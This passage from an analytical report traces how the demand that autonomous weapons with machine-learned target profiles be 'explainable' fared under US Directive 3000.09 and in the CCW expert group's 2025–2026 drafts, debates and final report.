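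Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally and establishing which individual object is the target. A commander who sends a drone to look for tanks does not yet have a particular tank to verify, so Sari argues that nobody can fully meet this duty when activating the weapon. The ICRC, by contrast, expects users to complete their assessments at that point.

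If Sari is right, the weapon's own recognition of a target is part of the verification. The legal question would then include how reliable the learned profile is at the place and time of the attack, which a review completed years earlier could not answer. A 2021 study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Sari cites, left open how long an assessment made before activation stays valid and whether users must keep it up to date.

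The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out one of the most detailed national procedures. It requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy but does not treat testing as a substitute for explanation. Designers must also use technology and data that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and explain. In addition to the legal review, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions to this approval requirement include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks.

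The wording is open to interpretation. "Relevant personnel" could mean the engineers and not the commander, though the directive separately requires training that helps commanders understand a system's capabilities and limitations. A modified weapon needs new approval from senior officials only if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved. Further changes to a fielded system still require appropriate testing, but senior officials might never review routine retraining. These officials can also request a waiver in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

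A directive is also easier to change than a treaty. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked about safeguards if it compressed testing. The deadline fell on 3 September, but Wood and Hamilton, writing nearly three weeks later, still treated the existing review as in force. They warn that machine-learning systems will be hard to test quickly even with less bureaucracy, and they propose placing legal and operational advisers inside arms companies so that review runs alongside development.

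Compliance is uneven in the meantime. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's oversight of responsible AI, and its cases included automatic target recognition. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes staffing problems and poor coordination in the office that leads this work. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) cites officials who say that AI weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

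## What have the UN talks done with the demand for explainable targeting?

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the main place where states have tried to write a rule on autonomous weapons that would bind more than one army. The word "explainable" has appeared in the group's drafts twice and been removed both times. The report that the group adopted in September 2026 doesn't include it. In November, the CCW's Review Conference gave the experts until 2028 to continue drafting.

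In 2023 the CCW's members asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Diplomats were drafting the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be legally binding. From 2024 the Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated successive drafts known as the rolling text. The consensus rule allowed a single state to block any wording.

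### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC made the best-known proposal to ban inexplicable weapons. Its president, Peter Maurer, presented the proposal in a speech to diplomats in 2021, according to Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*. The text, reprinted in ICRC (2022), recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The ICRC's main reason was that such weapons have indiscriminate effects. It also proposed a ban on targeting people and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

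The 2021 wording concerns effects, so whether it covers learned profiles is open to argument. A commander might be able to explain what a drone hit and how much damage it did, but not why the software took a harvester for a tank. ICRC (2026) later extended the proposed ban to weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. This version would apply to an opaque profile much more directly, because functioning includes the recognition itself and the change from "and" to "or" makes clear that failing any one of the three is enough.

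The ICRC supports its case by pointing out that states banned certain exploding bullets in 1868, and later blinding lasers, before armies had used them widely. The comparison is weaker than it was in 2021, because drones with machine-learned target recognition are already at the front in Ukraine.

Like the ICRC, several states favour what diplomats call the two-tier approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. Austria, Cuba, Norway, Panama, Peru and Switzerland defended it in September 2026. But the prohibitions in the GGE's drafts were never as broad as the ICRC's, and the demand for explanation ended up among the measures that states "should" take.

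### What the December 2025 draft allowed

An earlier version of the rolling text required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The version of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) contains none of these four words, and Human Rights Watch asked for explainability to be restored.

Two other provisions of that draft are relevant to learned profiles. One prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The other recommended that states ensure a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

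Neither provision would exclude a profile that developers trained before use and then froze. The second covers only changes the weapon makes itself, a gap PAX had pointed out three months earlier.

The ban on unforeseeable effects comes closer, but how much it prohibits depends on how much a commander has to anticipate. The commander in the earlier example could claim in good faith, based on the test results, to have anticipated the attack's effects, and could limit them by choosing a smaller area. The ban would stop the attack only if someone insisted on knowing about untested objects such as farm machines. The ICRC's reading of existing law would support that demand, but the draft did not specify this level of detail.

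The draft also recommended that states ensure people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. It named two ways to do this: testing, including realistic simulations, and guidance and training for commanders and operators. A state could do both without anyone knowing which features trigger recognition. In effect, the draft accepted testing as a way to gain understanding and did not also call for an explanation.

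Even these measures were recommendations, introduced by a phrase that described them as additional to states' legal obligations. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the group to delete that phrase because the campaign wanted states to negotiate the text into a binding instrument.

The December draft recommended restricting autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter, which would have reduced the harm from any target profile, learned or written. The restriction was gone by July, and ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for a rule confining these weapons to objects that are military by nature. Such a rule would exclude a profile of propane tanks, no matter how well its users understood it.

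### One clause, six versions

By July 2026 the Chair had restored all four concepts in a draft of the group's final report. According to the ICRC's working paper, the restored clause and the ban on unforeseeable effects together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

In August the Chair suggested removing "adequately", which he considered ambiguous, and making it clear that a weapon's effects had to be predictable as well as its operation. A revised draft on 3 September then dropped "explainable" from the clause. The adopted report contains none of the four concepts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The dates in the table follow the document list published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office.

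| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| Earlier rolling text | Effects adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | None of the four; people should understand capabilities, limitations and effects through testing and training |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | All four, with targeting functions "adequately" predictable and reliable |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | All four, without "adequately", covering both functioning and effects |
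| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | Adequately reliable, predictable and traceable |
| Final report, September 2026 | None of the four |

Removing "adequately" made the clause harder to accept, since without a qualifier a state could read "explainable" as a demand for a complete explanation.

### What states said about the four concepts

The debate on 2 September shows where the resistance came from. The record of its morning session, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), is an unofficial, machine-made transcript, so it is more reliable for each delegation's position than for its exact words.

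Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the clause, arguing that people can judge an attack beforehand only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that their judgement is useful only if the weapon behaves consistently (reliability). After an attack, the delegate said, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was responsible. Brazil's delegate divided the four properties in the same way.

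Richard Moyes's argument was about foresight before an attack, but Pakistan and Brazil linked foresight to predictability and valued explainability mainly as an aid to accountability. That made the word "explainability" easier to give up, because a log of the weapon's sensor data and decisions can also help an investigator. Stop Killer Robots stayed closer to Moyes's argument and told the meeting that users need an adequate functional understanding of a weapon to control it.

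The United Kingdom came closest to this view among the states. According to the UN transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people who make decisions about its development and use. She had doubts about the word "traceable". Some delegations seemed to take it to mean tracing a strike back to a responsible person, whereas engineers usually mean reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an output. Because the engineers' meaning is so close to explainability, she suggested keeping only "explainable".

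Russia objected that nobody had settled what the concepts meant or how armies would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not agree to mention the concepts without defining them. The United Arab Emirates also pointed to the lack of agreed definitions, though it supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability. India was willing to work on those two concepts but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", which are not terms of IHL. Its delegate said it was unclear what they would require of weapon designers.

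This is a fair objection to the drafting, since anything from a heat map to a full account of a network's calculations could count as an explanation, but definitions could resolve it.

Another group of states accepted the concepts but wanted the qualifier restored. France's ambassador said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. Türkiye similarly said that nobody could absolutely guarantee the predictability of a learning system. Australia wanted weapons to be sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform human judgement, and Singapore and Japan also supported a qualifier. Australia's version is useful because it ties the standard to a purpose, so an explanation that did not help the commander would not meet it.

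### The American and Israeli objections

In these sessions, the United States had serious concerns about the whole clause, not explainability in particular. It also objected to the sentence introducing the clause, arguing that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. Its proposed replacement kept only reliability from the four concepts. States would test a weapon's reliability, including that of its identification and selection functions, to ensure that people can understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with the rules on attack.

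The American delegation also opposed the ban on using weapons with unforeseeable effects. It could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects, but it considered the wording unclear and did not want a new prohibition on something existing rules already covered. Israel asked to remove the word "anticipated". Its delegate argued that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess expected civilian harm using the information available, and that unexpected things often happen in battle.

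Israel is right that the law does not demand certainty, but bad luck differs from a gap in knowledge that the army could have found before the attack. No test would have revealed that a shell would kill someone who had just walked round a corner. If a drone strikes a harvester because nobody tested it on harvesters, the army could have found the error beforehand. A ban worded in terms of reasonable anticipation could distinguish these cases without requiring perfect foresight.

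These exchanges stemmed from a disagreement about what the group was for. The Philippines' delegate described two camps, one content to restate IHL and the other convinced that autonomous weapons need further safeguards. Ireland and the ICRC, both in the second camp, pointed to the CCW's protocol on mines, which adds technical requirements to the general law. On that precedent, a technical standard such as explainability would fit in a CCW instrument. Switzerland's delegate later added that the clause used "should", so it could go beyond existing law without creating an obligation.

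A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested a way around the deadlock. It argued that most of the disputed clause's content would survive without the clause, because other parts of the draft already covered it. The ban on unforeseeable effects covered predictability, the provisions on testing and bias covered reliability, and the recommendation that people understand the weapon covered explainability. Only traceability was poorly represented, and a sentence requiring states to keep operational logs would fix that.

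This substitute is weaker than it looks for opaque profiles. The draft based understanding on testing and training, so it did not require anyone to find out why a weapon recognises its targets. The substitute also depended on passages that the United States and Israel wanted to change.

### How "explainable" dropped out

The Chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. It kept "traceable" and removed "explainable", the reverse of what the United Kingdom had suggested the day before.

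Austria, Chile, Pakistan and Peru expressed regret, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. But most supporters focused on saving what was left, because the United States now said it would prefer to delete the clause, and Israel agreed. Pakistan's delegate said his country was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier. Ireland's delegate wanted to keep the remaining concepts in some form so that later negotiators could build on them.

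A speaker from Nottingham University offered the definitions that Russia had said were missing. She defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly. Predictability meant being able to anticipate its outputs and behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use, and explainability meant understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions. Her definition of explainability is close to functional understanding and would not necessarily require an account of the network's internal calculations. It might have met some of the objections, but the session had only a day left.

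Observers could not attend the informal talks in which states worked on the most disputed passages. The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The Chair had proposed stopping the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date.

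Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Besides the four concepts, the final version dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it covers only IHL, where earlier drafts covered international law as a whole. Dropping the reference to design and development matters for learned profiles, because developers determine most of what a profile will match long before a commander receives the weapon. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL. Human Rights Watch does not specify whether the ban on unforeseeable effects kept its earlier wording.

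The report makes it harder for states to argue that weapons with target profiles fall outside the discussion. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair put on record shortly before adoption that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon not to exclude a weapon just because people have given it a category of targets, if the weapon itself determines which objects in that category to strike. A drone sent to find tanks using a learned profile therefore fits the description. The Chair distinguished this from cases where people have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

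Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. Its delegate added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Both are among the first things an outside expert would want to examine when assessing a learned profile.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that they negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the two years. A protocol would be an addition to the CCW, binding on the states that accepted it. Seven countries had earlier asked for a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

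Support for binding rules had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. By the middle of the conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition was reporting a higher number in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a state can want a treaty without wanting to negotiate one in the CCW or on the basis of the GGE's text.

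The conference also decided by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Instead, they told the expert group to spend two more years developing an instrument by consensus. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*). The result could be a treaty protocol or a document with only political weight.

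The agreed text therefore omits the explainability clause, but a state can propose it again. Ireland's delegate had described the elements as non-exhaustive, so that missing concepts could return later. Supporters would at least need to persuade the United States and Israel, which wanted the whole clause deleted, and India, which had reservations about the word "explainable", not to object. They could start with Russia's offer to work on definitions. A definition based on what a commander needs to know about false positives would also be closer to the campaigners' original concern than the word "explainable" alone.
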